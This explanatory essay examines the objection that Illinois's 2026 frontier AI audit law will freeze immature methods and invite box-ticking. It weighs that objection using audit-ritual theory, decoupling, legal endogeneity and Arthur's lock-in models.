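# Do early audit mandates for frontier AI freeze weak methods and produce box-ticking?

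## The objection and the dispute over mandatory frontier AI audits

In an audit, an outside party examines whether a company's claims or conduct meet stated criteria and then issues a report. In a financial audit, for example, an accountant from another firm compares a company's books with the accounting rules and signs an opinion on them. An audit method is the procedure, test or metric the auditor uses to reach a conclusion, such as tracing each invoice in a sample to a payment. An audit mandate legally requires a company to have itself audited.

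On July 6, 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that requires audits of the developers of frontier AI, the largest and most capable models. Dougherty (2026) reported that it is the first state requirement of its kind in the United States. The audits start in January 2028, so no report under the law exists yet.

Technology trade associations had asked the legislature, and then the governor, to drop the audits as premature. Their letters draw on a more general objection to early mandates. Many methods for checking frontier AI are immature. Nobody has established their accuracy, and specialists expect to replace them soon. According to the objection, if lawmakers require these methods now, weak methods will stay in use and companies will learn to pass the audits without becoming any safer.

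### Checking procedures and testing models

Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model for help with biological weapons and to hold back any model that scores above a set threshold. An auditor of procedures compares the test logs and the minutes of the release decision with that promise. She can do this well without knowing whether the test is any good. Somebody else has to question the model and work out whether it would really help an attacker. That work is an evaluation, a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. An evaluation can feed into an audit, but a company can pass the procedural audit with a dangerous model by faithfully running a useless test, or fail it with a harmless model by skipping a promised step.

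The Illinois law is mostly about procedures. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its audit duty to "large frontier developers", which are companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The law firm Cooley (2026) saw this as a shift from requiring companies to document their risk management to requiring them to show that it operates as intended. Another firm, Akerman, called the bill "intentionally modest".

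Audits still depend indirectly on evaluations. A framework has to describe how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which in practice is largely by testing. An auditor who confirms that the promised tests took place is relying on those tests without judging them.

### The dispute in Illinois

Earlier attempts to require audits in other states had failed. California's SB 1047 of 2024 would have required third-party audits of developers' risk assessments and safeguards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of a later bill, SB 53. The governor vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 also included an audit requirement for a time, starting in 2030, but lawmakers removed it before passage, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wrote in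 *Show Your Work* (2026) that New York's RAISE Act lost its audit clause after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

Illinois kept the audit clause but rewrote it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 11, required audits from January 2027 and required auditors only to work "consistent with best practices". It did not limit who could be an auditor. John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, said in committee that he saw nothing to rule out his next-door neighbour, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Later amendments moved the start to 2028, required auditors to have demonstrated competence, and barred financial interests between auditor and developer.

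This did not satisfy the trade associations. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told the committee on May 20 that the state would make private actors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, certifications or clear guardrails. Two days later the Consumer Technology Association (2026), which represents more than 1,200 companies, wrote to the bill's Senate sponsor that there were too few qualified auditors and no consensus on the standards they should follow. It wanted Illinois to wait and see how the California and New York laws worked.

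*Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), which the trade association NetChoice addressed to a House committee on May 26, is the longest attack. Under the theme of "nonexistent infrastructure", NetChoice wrote that frontier model safety has no recognised auditing standards, certified auditors or established methodology, yet companies would face penalties of up to $3 million. (The Act caps the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.) NetChoice objected that the bill offers no pathway for creating standards or auditors, and said explicitly that it was not just asking for time while a market developed.

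NetChoice also wrote that the audit requirement "becomes theater", but it was objecting to undefined terms rather than to box-ticking. It argued that an auditor cannot certify "meaningful human oversight" when nobody has said what counts as meaningful. Part of its criticism is misplaced, because two of the terms it attacked, "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and "child safety risk", do not appear in the Act's own sections as the legislature passed them. A week later, in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, NetChoice's vice president of government affairs, Bos (2026), asked the governor for a veto or, failing that, the removal of the audit clause. She repeated the infrastructure argument nearly word for word but left out the passage on undefined terms, including the "theater" remark.

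*SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), a June 5 letter from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), comes closest to stating the general objection. CCIA called the audits "premature" and warned that without a trusted framework they could become "process for process's sake". As an alternative, it pointed to Virginia, which has directed a state department to study whether a system of independent verification organisations (private bodies that a government approves to verify AI developers' compliance) is feasible, and whether measurable and objective metrics exist for them to use. CCIA said Illinois should likewise first find out whether credible auditors exist, what standards they would apply, how the state would keep them consistent and accountable, and whether it needs to license them.

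Not all the companies that the law would bind shared these worries. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill throughout, as Schweikert (2026) reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, and it passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. After the signing, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, listed "independent, objective audits" among the core elements that states should copy from one another, but he wanted highly technical reviews left to federal experts rather than the states. OpenAI thus distinguishes between auditing procedures and testing models. It accepts state audits of companies' compliance but wants the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems.

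These endorsements alone don't show whether the developers who know the methods best think the audits are workable or expect to pass them easily, as the objection predicts.

Supporters gave three replies to the objection that the mandate was premature. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said lawmakers had looked into the supply of auditors and found a growing group of small specialist firms, as well as large international accounting firms, able to do the work. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argued that developers, regulators and auditors have enough time to prepare because the audits begin only in 2028, and that the law itself should encourage the development of expertise and standards. The Center also argued that the audit is modest because it verifies compliance with the developer's own published framework, not the model's capabilities or the adequacy of its safeguards.

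The reply about modesty concedes part of the objection. The NYU centre agrees that safety benchmarks are "contested and elusive" but denies that the Illinois audit depends on them. This has some merit, because accountants have general standards for planning an audit, gathering evidence and reporting on it, and a check of whether a company kept its promises can borrow from them. Advocates also draw this comparison. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* presents AI auditors as the counterparts of financial accounting firms. But if an audit doesn't assess whether safeguards are adequate, a company can pass it without reducing the risk. The reply therefore avoids the charge that the method is immature by defending a kind of audit that is more open to the charge of box-ticking. The NYU centre acknowledges part of this problem. It notes that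 several laboratories publish frameworks with commitments too vague to audit meaningfully, and it says the law's success depends on concrete frameworks.

### The argument before 2026

The case against early audits is older than the Illinois bill. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, gathered public comments on AI accountability and summarised the dispute over mandatory audits in *Required Evaluations* (2024). TechNet called mandatory third-party audits of AI "premature". The HR Policy Association, writing about software for employment decisions, argued that mature and accepted standards for evaluating bias did not yet exist. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents health insurers, called third-party audits "immature" as a way to detect or reduce bias. Another commenter, AI Audit, wanted policy to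 focus on internal assessments and warned of bureaucratic checklists.

Others pressed for mandates. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, recommended that developers of foundation models face third-party audits of their models and governance, before and after release. One commenter, Farley, thought the market would probably reward lax audits if left alone. OpenAI, which later took a different position, thought voluntary commitments should be enough for pre-deployment testing, among other matters.

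NTIA acknowledged the arguments against audit requirements, including the lack of standards and the cost to small businesses, but supported requiring independent evaluations where the risk warrants them. One of its reasons contradicts the argument that mandates freeze weak methods. NTIA wrote that requirements create an incentive for stronger evaluation systems, which implies that methods mature because people have to use them.

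The comments on hiring and insurance concerned bias in particular decisions, which is a different problem from catastrophic risk, so they are not evidence that frontier methods are weak. They do show that the "premature" objection persists, since TechNet was making much the same complaint more than two years later about a different technology. The methods may have stayed immature all that time, or the objectors might have complained whatever state the methods were in. To rule out the second possibility, an objector has to say in advance what would count as "mature". CCIA's list of questions is a start, but it includes no standard for judging whether the answers are good enough.

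### The objection in five premises

None of these documents sets the argument out in full. Its strongest version needs five premises:

- P1. Present methods for auditing frontier AI are provisional.
- P2. A mandate makes the method in use at enactment the one that satisfies the law.
- P3. That method then outlasts its validity.
- P4. Companies and auditors work to pass, so the results lose their connection with risk.
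- P5. This is worse than waiting.

P2 and P3 together are the claim that mandates freeze weak methods. Economists call the state that P3 describes lock-in, where a method stays in use after a better one exists because changing costs too much. Lock-in results from path dependence, in which early choices shape which later choices are affordable or likely. P4 is the claim about box-ticking. It predicts decoupling, a gap between an audit result and the real risk. The extreme form is ritual verification, which is checking that produces reassurance and paperwork whether or not it detects the risk. The accounting scholar Michael Power wrote the best-known critique of audits along these lines.

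Either claim can be true without the other. An auditor may work honestly with a test that became outdated two years ago, in which case P3 holds and P4 does not. A sound method can also turn into box-ticking once a company's sales depend on the result. That would support P4 without relying on P1, and it would count against audit mandates whenever they were introduced.

The objection depends on P5. If the first four premises all hold, they imply only that early audits will be poor. Legislators could still have reason to mandate them, because poor audits may be better than none, or may be a necessary step toward better ones. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights relies on the second possibility when it calls the law a catalyst.

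The trade associations' case covers this list unevenly. All of them argue for something like P1, mostly by saying that standards are missing. CCIA touches on P4 with its phrase about process and on P5 with its call for a study. None of them argues for P2 or P3. The only person in the Illinois debate to speak of anything getting "locked in" was Jon Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab. He called the bill a positive development with a low baseline, and he feared that modest standards of accountability would become the long-term norm. An opponent of audits who worries about lock-in concludes that the state should wait, whereas Iwry treats the present duties as a minimum to build on.

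### Scarce auditors and vague duties

Much of the dispute in Illinois was about two other complaints, which are easy to confuse with the objection because they appear in the same letters.

The first is that auditors are scarce. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, presents the statute as describing a profession that does not exist. This may be true, and it would make it difficult to start audits in 2028, but it is a problem of supply. Ending the scarcity would not answer the objection, because a thousand well-trained auditors could all use a test that misses the danger. Didech's answer about boutique firms and accounting firms therefore neither supports nor weakens P1 to P5. The delay to 2028 helps with supply more than with freezing, since eighteen months may change which method is in use when the audits begin but do not stop that method from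 becoming entrenched.

The second complaint, that the duty is vague, relates to the objection in almost the opposite way. A legislature can fix vagueness by specifying which test a developer must run and what score it must reach. That would give NetChoice the defined methodology it wants, but the statute itself would then make P2 true.

Opponents of SB 315 complain that it defines no audit method, but a statute that defines no method cannot freeze one directly. The Act refers auditors to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and makes them describe their own methodology in the report, which leaves them free to change it from year to year. Opponents who argue that this law will freeze methods therefore have to show that it would do so indirectly, and there are plausible ways it could. The first audits in 2028 could become the model for what is "generally accepted" because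 there is nothing else to copy. Developers could write today's tests into their frameworks and keep them because an auditor has already accepted them. Official guidance could also become binding in practice. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit is, which is a sensible remedy for vagueness but could easily entrench a provisional method. All of these effects are conjecture until the audits start, and each would fix a method less firmly than a test written into law.

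### What evidence bears on which premise

The premises are claims of different kinds, and for some of them the only evidence comes from outside AI.

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it | How close it is to frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| P1: methods are provisional | How quickly evaluations stop being informative; whether a second auditor with the same access reaches the same result (re-performance) | Direct for evaluations, thin for audits |
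| P2: the mandate fixes the method | The wording of the laws and proposals | Direct |
| P3: the method outlasts its validity | Economic models of lock-in; the history of older laws that prescribed a test | Analogy |
| P4: results lose their connection with risk | Social theory of auditing; a randomised experiment on pollution audits; the first AI audit laws in force; what developers do with evaluation findings | Mostly analogy; the first AI audit laws cover other kinds of system |
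| P5: waiting is better | A comparison of what happens with and without a mandate | Almost none before 2028 |

P2 is the easiest to check because anyone can read a statute. If it is clearly false, the freezing claim would have to rely on the indirect routes. P4 has the best evidence from outside the field, since a randomised experiment can separate the effect of the audit rules from other differences between companies. However, applying results about factory smoke to language models is still a large extrapolation.

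P5 is the hardest because it compares two futures, only one of which will happen in any given state. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted a warning that measures taken on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if capabilities jump suddenly. If researchers would improve audit methods without a mandate, delaying a few years would lose only the protection that weak audits would have given. But if methods improve mainly because companies have to buy audits and auditors have to defend their work, a state that waits for mature methods may find them no more mature when it returns to the question.

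## Theory of how audits turn into ritual

P4, the claim that companies will pass audits without becoming safer, has a well-developed theory behind it. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, set it out in a pamphlet, *The Audit Explosion* (1994), and a book, *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). He wrote about Britain, where the word "audit" had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. He wanted to explain why people kept asking for more audits when it was so unclear what existing ones achieved.

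### Power's argument

Power's argument starts from distrust. Shareholders can't watch the managers who run their company, so they pay an outsider to check the accounts. British governments had a similar problem in the 1980s, when they handed the running of public services to local managers but still wanted control from the centre. Power says they responded by borrowing the financial audit. *There is no such thing as audit society* (Maltby, 2007), a hostile reading of an early version of his argument, quotes his description of audit as a "shadow of hierarchy" that kept up the appearance of central control.

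It is also unclear what an audit establishes. Many people expect auditors to uncover fraud or warn of a coming collapse, but auditors promise much less. Accountants call this difference the expectations gap and tend to see it as a threat to their profession. Power thought it suited both auditors and regulators, because auditors could charge fees that matched the high expectations and regulators could point to a high level of assurance. The gap persists because a clean report looks the same whether or not the company is sound, so outsiders seldom learn whether a particular audit was any good unless the company fails.

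Large organisations also do too much for an outsider to check directly, so auditors began checking the systems that control the work instead of the work itself. In a hospital, for example, an auditor checks whether there is a procedure for reviewing treatment and whether the hospital follows it, not how doctors treat patients. Illinois will require audits of this kind.

An auditor can check a control system only if people leave records of using it, so in the last step the organisation rearranges its work to produce those records. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) quotes a 1996 article in which Power called auditing "an active process of making things auditable", and recommends that AI developers build auditability into the way they work. Power was more wary, because he thought the records could come to define good performance, so that a well-documented hospital would count as a good one.

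The theory explains how audits can turn into ritual even when everyone involved is honest and responds sensibly to a demand for proof, so evidence that auditors are honest does not refute it.

### Decoupling and colonisation

Power's book describes two ways audits can fail. In decoupling, the audit happens separately from the real work and has little effect on it. In colonisation, the organisation reshapes its work around what an auditor can check.

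In an invented case of decoupling, a developer promises in its frontier AI framework that a safety committee will review every model before release. In practice, the head of product decides when to release, and a compliance officer sends the committee minutes to sign a few days later. The auditor asks for the minutes of all nine releases that year, receives nine signed sets and reports full compliance. The engineers build and release models as they did before, and most don't know an audit took place.

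A second invented developer takes its audit seriously. Its ten safety testers used to improvise attacks on each new model and follow up whatever looked odd. The auditor can't check a hunch against a document, so she asks for a fixed list of questions, a pass mark and a log. Two years later, eight of the ten testers spend their time maintaining a list of 600 questions. Their log is complete and accurate, and every model passes. When a new model has a dangerous ability that the list doesn't cover, nobody is looking for it.

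A stricter auditor might catch the first company by comparing the dates on the minutes with the release dates, but would probably add another 200 questions to the second company's list. Lawmakers who respond to decoupling by demanding more thorough records therefore risk pushing companies into colonisation. Something similar may happen to auditors. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) warns that the "standardising grip" of traditional audit firms may crush more ambitious research on how to audit algorithms.

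Both invented companies are examples of decoupling in P4's broad sense. The organisation scholars Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell use "means-ends decoupling" for cases like the second company, which does follow its procedure although the procedure no longer serves its purpose. Power (2019) adopted their term in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* and called the audit society a large-scale case of it.

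### Why organisations keep procedure and work apart

The idea of decoupling goes back to Meyer and Rowan (1977). *Institutionalized Organizations* argues that organisations have so many formal procedures that their staff ignore because the procedures bring legitimacy. A university, for example, would lose money and support if it lacked the departments people expect, even if few students enrol in some of them.

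The procedures an organisation is expected to follow often interfere with its work, and close inspection would expose the conflict. Organisations that depend on legitimacy therefore avoid looking closely, and the inspections they still hold become ceremonies. These organisations make their goals vague ("Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," Meyer and Rowan wrote), leave practical decisions to professionals and let data on results disappear from view.

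Meyer and Rowan did not think of this as fraud. Staff who trust one another often sort out the work informally, and the two sociologists thought this might be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts when the official rules don't fit the task. A developer with a decoupled audit could thus be doing excellent safety work, but the audit would give outsiders no information about it.

They expected decoupling mainly where results are hard to judge. Customers and governments can inspect a car, and a court can condemn a bad one, but it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. Catastrophic risk from AI is also hard to judge. A model may run for years without an incident whether or not it could help someone build a weapon, so nobody can tell from the developer's results which kind it has released.

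### How companies' own procedures become the legal standard

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, explained why courts and regulators often fail to recognize when compliance is only ceremonial. She studied American employment discrimination law, which banned discrimination but was vague about what employers had to do to comply. According to *Organizations and Law*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on her 1992 and 1999 articles, companies at first responded in many different ways. Some responses won acceptance because they were good at showing effort, and other companies copied them.

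The copied procedures then entered the law. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, in *When organizations rule*, call this "legal endogeneity", meaning the law takes its content from the organisations it is supposed to govern. Grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies first become symbols of compliance inside companies. Judges later defer to them too, so an employer can defend itself by pointing to a procedure that may have done little for its employees. Edelman's book *Working Law* (2016) uses this process to explain why civil rights legislation may do little to reduce inequality at work.

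Edelman's theory suggests how the first audits in Illinois could settle what is "generally accepted" there, because state officials may come to accept as proof of compliance whatever practices developers and their auditors have made common. This would make P2 true through habit. It would also weaken the case for delay, because companies can design their procedures and copy one another's while the legislature waits.

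The parallel is limited because a judge in a discrimination case sees one employer and one complaint, whereas a state agency that receives audit reports from a handful of large developers every year could compare them. Some grievance procedures also do protect people, and it is an open question when a procedure that began as a symbol starts to work.

### The audit trail

Power's early work described the damage audits do but left open why the people they burden go on to extend them. In his 2019 article, he looks for the answer in the audit trail, the chain of documents that lets someone trace a reported figure back to the event behind it. He argues that producing these documents gradually changes the people who produce them, and he illustrates how with a "stylized but not entirely fictional" story.

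A chief executive emails a university researcher to say that her work has helped his company, and she thinks no more about it. Then the government requires universities to report the impact of their research outside academia, and the email becomes evidence. At the first stage, she thinks the exercise is crude and complies because her dean pressures her. Power expects decoupling and outright box-ticking at this stage. At the second stage, her case study gets the top score, colleagues ask her for advice, and she wants to improve the system instead of abolishing it. By the third stage, she is soliciting such emails and editing them for inspectors, and she sees "impact" as a plain fact about research. Power writes that at this stage people reproduce the audit trail whether or not it works.

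How fast audits turn into ritual depends on the setting. People resist less when the new records resemble ones they already keep, or when they spend their free time rating restaurants or tracking their health. A powerful compliance department speeds up the process, and so does fear of blame, which leads organisations to document more than anyone asked for. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made American companies report on their internal controls, and they produced records far beyond what the law required. Developers who face penalties in Illinois might do the same.

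The article is much more favourable to auditing than the book was. Power points out that airline pilots don't resent their checklists, which pilots usually design, and that a tick on the list both confirms a check and records it. He also grants that Sarbanes-Oxley, despite the box-checking, eventually made internal controls visible as something that matters. He argues more generally that values such as sustainability have little influence in an organisation until somebody turns them into records, even though the records may distort them. The same could be true of safety at an AI company, where a team without records may be easy to overrule. But visibility is a modest benefit, and Power doesn't show that Sarbanes-Oxley reduced fraud.

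Power's latest essay, *Auditability in the digital age* (2026), is even more pessimistic. As companies run more of their business on algorithms, auditors have to use algorithms too, and he fears that the audit will become "one app attached to auditee systems". The evidence would then come from the same systems the auditor is supposed to check. Human auditors would curate models and their decisions, but no one could understand the underlying algorithms. Power calls these thoughts provocations and asks researchers to study whether they are right. An auditor of frontier AI who relied on a developer's own test software and logs would be in a similar position, even if the tests were accurate.

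### Thin evidence

Power's theory is widely quoted but has had little systematic testing. Maltby accuses him of an "aversion to empirics" and says he avoids defining audit, which lets him treat medical, environmental and company audits as one phenomenon. She also gives examples of audits that were more than ritual. In 1997 the accounting firm Ernst & Young reported lethal dangers to workers at a Nike factory in Vietnam, in an audit that Nike had paid for. British product standards help to distinguish safe electrical goods from ones that could electrocute people. She sees the whole thesis as a complaint by professionals who dislike being accountable.

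That last charge is about motives and doesn't affect the argument. The Nike case is more useful because it shows that auditors can report bad news to a paying client, though one case doesn't show how often this happens. Maltby's strongest evidence is a 2004 study of public management in eight countries by Christopher Hood and colleagues. They found no dramatic growth of audit and suggested that Power had selected on the dependent variable, meaning that he picked cases because they showed the result he wanted to explain. This damages the claim that audit exploded but is less relevant to P4, since the number of audits in a country could stay constant even if every one were a ritual.

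Power has conceded a good deal to his critics. He published an article of "second thoughts" in 2000, and Maltby reports that in 2003 he wrote that evidence of negative consequences was growing but by no means complete. He also thought that researchers should concentrate on gathering such evidence, which would repeat the mistake that Hood and colleagues complained of. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) lists three weaknesses that critics had found: the focus on Britain, the selection of cases, and the lack of any mechanism to explain why audit persists. Power offers the audit trail model as his answer. The model does supply a mechanism, but its main illustration is a semi-fictional researcher whose troubles follow a British policy, so the criticisms about Britain and case selection stand.

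The early version is also hard to refute. If an audit misses a fraud, Power expects people to demand more audits, and if it finds nothing, he expects false comfort. The later model is better because its predictions could fail. For example, box-ticking should be more common where the required records have little to do with people's existing work. At an AI developer, a new form on safety culture should therefore produce more box-ticking than test logs, which engineers keep anyway. Power leaves less room to refute the central claim. He writes that it is difficult to imagine a setting in which audit trails never take hold, and that a single counter-example would not necessarily undermine their general logic.

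The most direct test of P4 is to compare audit results with a separate measurement of the risk. Decoupling predicts that the two are unrelated and that companies behave the same after their first audit as before it. Colonisation predicts progress on the audited items and neglect of everything else. If audited companies also improved on hazards the auditor never examined, neither account would fit. Researchers could run this test on pollution audits by measuring the factories' emissions again. The first AI audit laws and the record of frontier evaluations allow only rougher comparisons, because nobody can measure catastrophic risk the way they can measure emissions.

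### Whether the age of the method matters

Most of the theory does not depend on audit methods being immature. Power based it on the financial audit, one of the oldest kinds, and Maltby points out that written accounts of auditing at the English Exchequer date from the 1170s. Financial auditors had centuries of practice behind them when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen missed the fraud at Enron. If mature audits also turn into rituals, waiting for AI audits to mature will not keep them from becoming rituals too.

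The immaturity of audit methods matters where it makes results hard to judge. Meyer and Rowan expected ceremony in organisations with ambiguous technologies and outputs that are hard to appraise, and Bromley and Powell expected means-ends decoupling where nobody is sure that the means serve the ends. A new test for dangerous capabilities fits both descriptions. If researchers developed one that reliably predicted harm, companies would have less room for ceremony, and a legislature would have gained something by waiting for it. But time alone may not produce such a test. In Meyer and Rowan's example, American schools moved over the years from specific training, judged by strict standards of efficiency, towards vaguely defined services judged by certificates.

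Power's model also links box-ticking to newness, in this case the newness of a company's internal record-keeping. If a state waited until 2035 for a better test, it would still have to get developers through the resentful first stage then, unless they had already started keeping suitable records on their own. This is an argument for encouraging voluntary audits first. It is a weaker argument for waiting until the methods are accurate, because in Power's third stage the record-keeping is mature, the files are complete and staff help auditors, but people have stopped asking whether the records measure anything.

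## Theory of how a provisional method becomes hard to replace

Mandates could freeze weak methods (P2 and P3) even if everyone takes audits seriously. People who each choose sensibly may still all end up using the worse of two methods. The economist W. Brian Arthur set out a full model of how this happens in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published its best-known version in 1989.

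### Arthur's model of competing methods

Arthur imagined two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an obsolete one. Users arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer A for their own reasons, and half prefer B. Each user adopts whichever technology benefits them more when they arrive, and keeps it. A technology's benefits grow with the number of people who have already adopted it, because people improve it as they gain experience with it. Economists call this increasing returns.

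The same model can be applied to audit methods instead of technologies. Suppose there are two audit methods, and a developer gets 10 points from the one it prefers and 8 from the other, plus 0.5 for every developer already using the method it picks.

| Existing users of A and B | Payoffs if the next developer prefers A | Payoffs if the next developer prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | A 10, B 8 | A 8, B 10 |
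| 4 and 0 | A 12, B 8 | A 10, B 10 |
| 5 and 0 | A 12.5, B 8 | A 10.5, B 10 |
| 20 and 0 | A 20, B 8 | A 18, B 10 |

Once A leads by more than 4 users, even developers that prefer B choose A. Each new choice widens the lead, so B never gets another user. The threshold of 4 is the gap between the two base payoffs (2) divided by the bonus per user (0.5).

If developers choose freely, each choice is equally likely to raise or lower one method's lead by one. It takes 25 choices on average for one method to get 5 ahead and win, and each method is equally likely to do so. Even an observer who knew all the payoffs couldn't predict the winner without knowing the order in which developers arrive. A law that makes the first five developers use A ensures that A wins, because the sixth would choose A even if the legislature repealed the law the next day.

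At 20 to 0, B must improve by more than 8 points before the developers who prefer it will switch, and by more than 12 before every developer will. Most of this barrier exists because each developer has to switch alone. If they all switched together, they would keep the bonus, and an improvement of just over 2 points would leave every one of them better off.

The result depends on the bonus, because without it half of the later developers would choose B whatever the first five were required to do. If a method instead becomes more expensive as it spreads, an early lead tends to shrink. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which costs more as suitable dam sites become scarce. Audits might also become more expensive at first, because scarce auditors could charge more as demand for their method grew.

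Supporters of early mandates can also draw on Arthur's model, because the winning method improves as people learn by using it. Supersonic aircraft, for example, improved rapidly once designers could learn from actual flights. NTIA relied on a similar process when it argued that requirements would strengthen evaluation systems. Developers could settle on A for good and still have a much better version of it in 2035 than in 2028. P3 is therefore most plausible if a law fixes the exact version of a method, or if the method has a flaw that practice can't remove.

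### The keyboard dispute

The best-known example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. In Arthur's account, Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in the 1870s to make his machine jam less often. Employers bought the machines, typists learned the layout, and other manufacturers copied it. The economic historian Paul David made the story famous in 1985, arguing that the industry had standardised too early on the wrong system and that decentralised decisions had kept it there. He also repeated a claim that typists who retrained on the rival Dvorak layout would recover the cost in about ten days.

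Two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, re-examined the evidence in *Path Dependence* (1998). They report that most claims for the Dvorak layout come from August Dvorak's own writings. Supporters often cite a US Navy study, but Dvorak supervised it as a lieutenant commander, and Liebowitz and Margolis consider it rigged. Other studies found little or no advantage. A company with many typists could also have switched on its own if the gain had been large.

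They use home video to show that users can leave an early leader. Sony's Beta format had a two-year head start, but the rival VHS offered longer recordings, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. If the keyboard isn't an example of lock-in, the theory loses its most famous evidence, though neither story proves lock-in never happens. Arthur himself wrote that nobody had yet shown whether his results applied to the actual economy.

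### When lock-in is a mistake

An old method can survive for good reasons. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis count its survival as a failure only if people know of a better option and don't switch, even though the benefit would exceed the cost. They see nothing inefficient in keeping a method when switching would cost more than it gained, and they don't blame people for a choice that looks wrong only in light of later knowledge.

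Liebowitz and Margolis expect real failures to be rare because somebody could make money by correcting them. They take a table from Arthur's 1989 article in which A is worth 10 points to each of its first users and B only 4, but B is worth more once enough people use it. Arthur concluded that everyone would choose A. For a hundred users, however, B is worth 1,750 points in total and A only 1,450, so an owner of B could afford to pay the early users to choose it. (Liebowitz and Margolis put B's total at 2,090, apparently by counting one step too many.) Users who could foresee how many others would follow might choose B without being paid.

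This makes P3 harder to establish. Auditors who keep an old test for two more years are not making a mistake if retraining would cost more than the better test is worth. But according to P1, specialists already expect to replace today's methods soon. A legislature that knows this and still makes its chosen method hard to change is making an avoidable mistake, because it could make the method easy to change without postponing the audits.

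The profit argument is weaker for audits than for video recorders. Developers buy the audits and may prefer a weaker test because it is easier to pass, while much of the benefit of a better test for catastrophic risk goes to the public. An inventor with a more accurate test might therefore struggle to sell it, even if its value to society far exceeded the cost of switching. Liebowitz and Margolis are confident only about markets. They are "less sanguine" that law reliably escapes path dependence where it evolves from earlier law.

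### From markets to law

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson argues that increasing returns are at least as common in politics as in markets, and often harder to escape. He takes four sources of increasing returns from Arthur: set-up costs, learning, the advantage of doing what others do, and the wish to back the likely winner. All four can apply to a law or a public agency.

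Politics lacks much of what corrects mistakes in markets. A company with a bad process loses customers to its rivals, but a state agency seldom has rivals. Managers can look at profits, whereas officials often can't tell which part of a policy failed. Politicians also bear the burden of a change now, while their successors get the benefit. Pierson quotes David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who refused in 1981 to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem". Finally, legislators often deliberately make laws hard for the next majority to change.

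Pierson supports this with illustrations and does not measure how often bad policies survive. He acknowledges that governments have one advantage over markets because they can order everyone to switch at once, as Britain did when it adopted the metric system. In the example with 20 developers, such an order would cut the improvement that B needs from 12 points to about 2. A state that can mandate a method can also mandate its replacement if somebody in government notices the problem and acts, but Pierson doubts that governments will often do so when switching is expensive.

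Some evidence suggests that the first law doesn't always set the pattern. Liebowitz and Margolis cite a study by Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein of American state statutes on limited liability companies. The statutes tended to become uniform, but the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard. If AI laws develop the same way, other states may adopt similar laws that don't follow Illinois's.

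Oona Hathaway argues in *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001) that each court decision makes a similar one more likely, because judges must respect precedent. The order in which disputes reach the courts can also change the outcome. She concludes that courts should consider relaxing the rule of precedent where its drawbacks are especially serious. Her argument concerns judge-made law, so it applies to audits only if courts or enforcement agencies come to decide what counts as an adequate audit.

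Precedent can also make it harder to notice that change is needed. According to *The Path Dependence of the Law*, judges who see nothing new in a case have less need to justify their decision, so they may not notice that conditions have changed. An auditor who repeats last year's accepted test is in a similar position. Courts differ in how firmly they follow precedent. *How the Court's Path Dependence Affects Its Role as a Relational Actor* describes the European Court of Justice as distinctive because it almost never retreats from a position, whereas other supreme courts retreat more often.

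Sourgens (2016), in *The Virtue of Path Dependence in the Law*, defends this slowness, arguing that law tied to precedent remains open to new facts, protects people's freedom, and improves in steps that last. His argument may hold for a legal system that develops over centuries, but it is little help with a test that could be out of date in eighteen months.

### How an audit method could become entrenched

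Suppose every auditor in Illinois starts in 2028 by using the same 500 questions about biological weapons. An audit firm trains thirty people to ask the questions and grade the answers, and developers write software to produce logs in the format the auditors want. They would have to pay for training and software again if they adopted another test. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) compares an organisation's information channels and codes to durable capital assets. The auditors' forms and grading rules would be such a code, and companies would be as reluctant to scrap them as to scrap working machinery.

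By 2031, officials would have several years of scores to compare. A new test would break the series just as it began to show a trend. Auditors could run both tests for a year to connect the old scores with the new ones, but someone would have to pay for the extra work.

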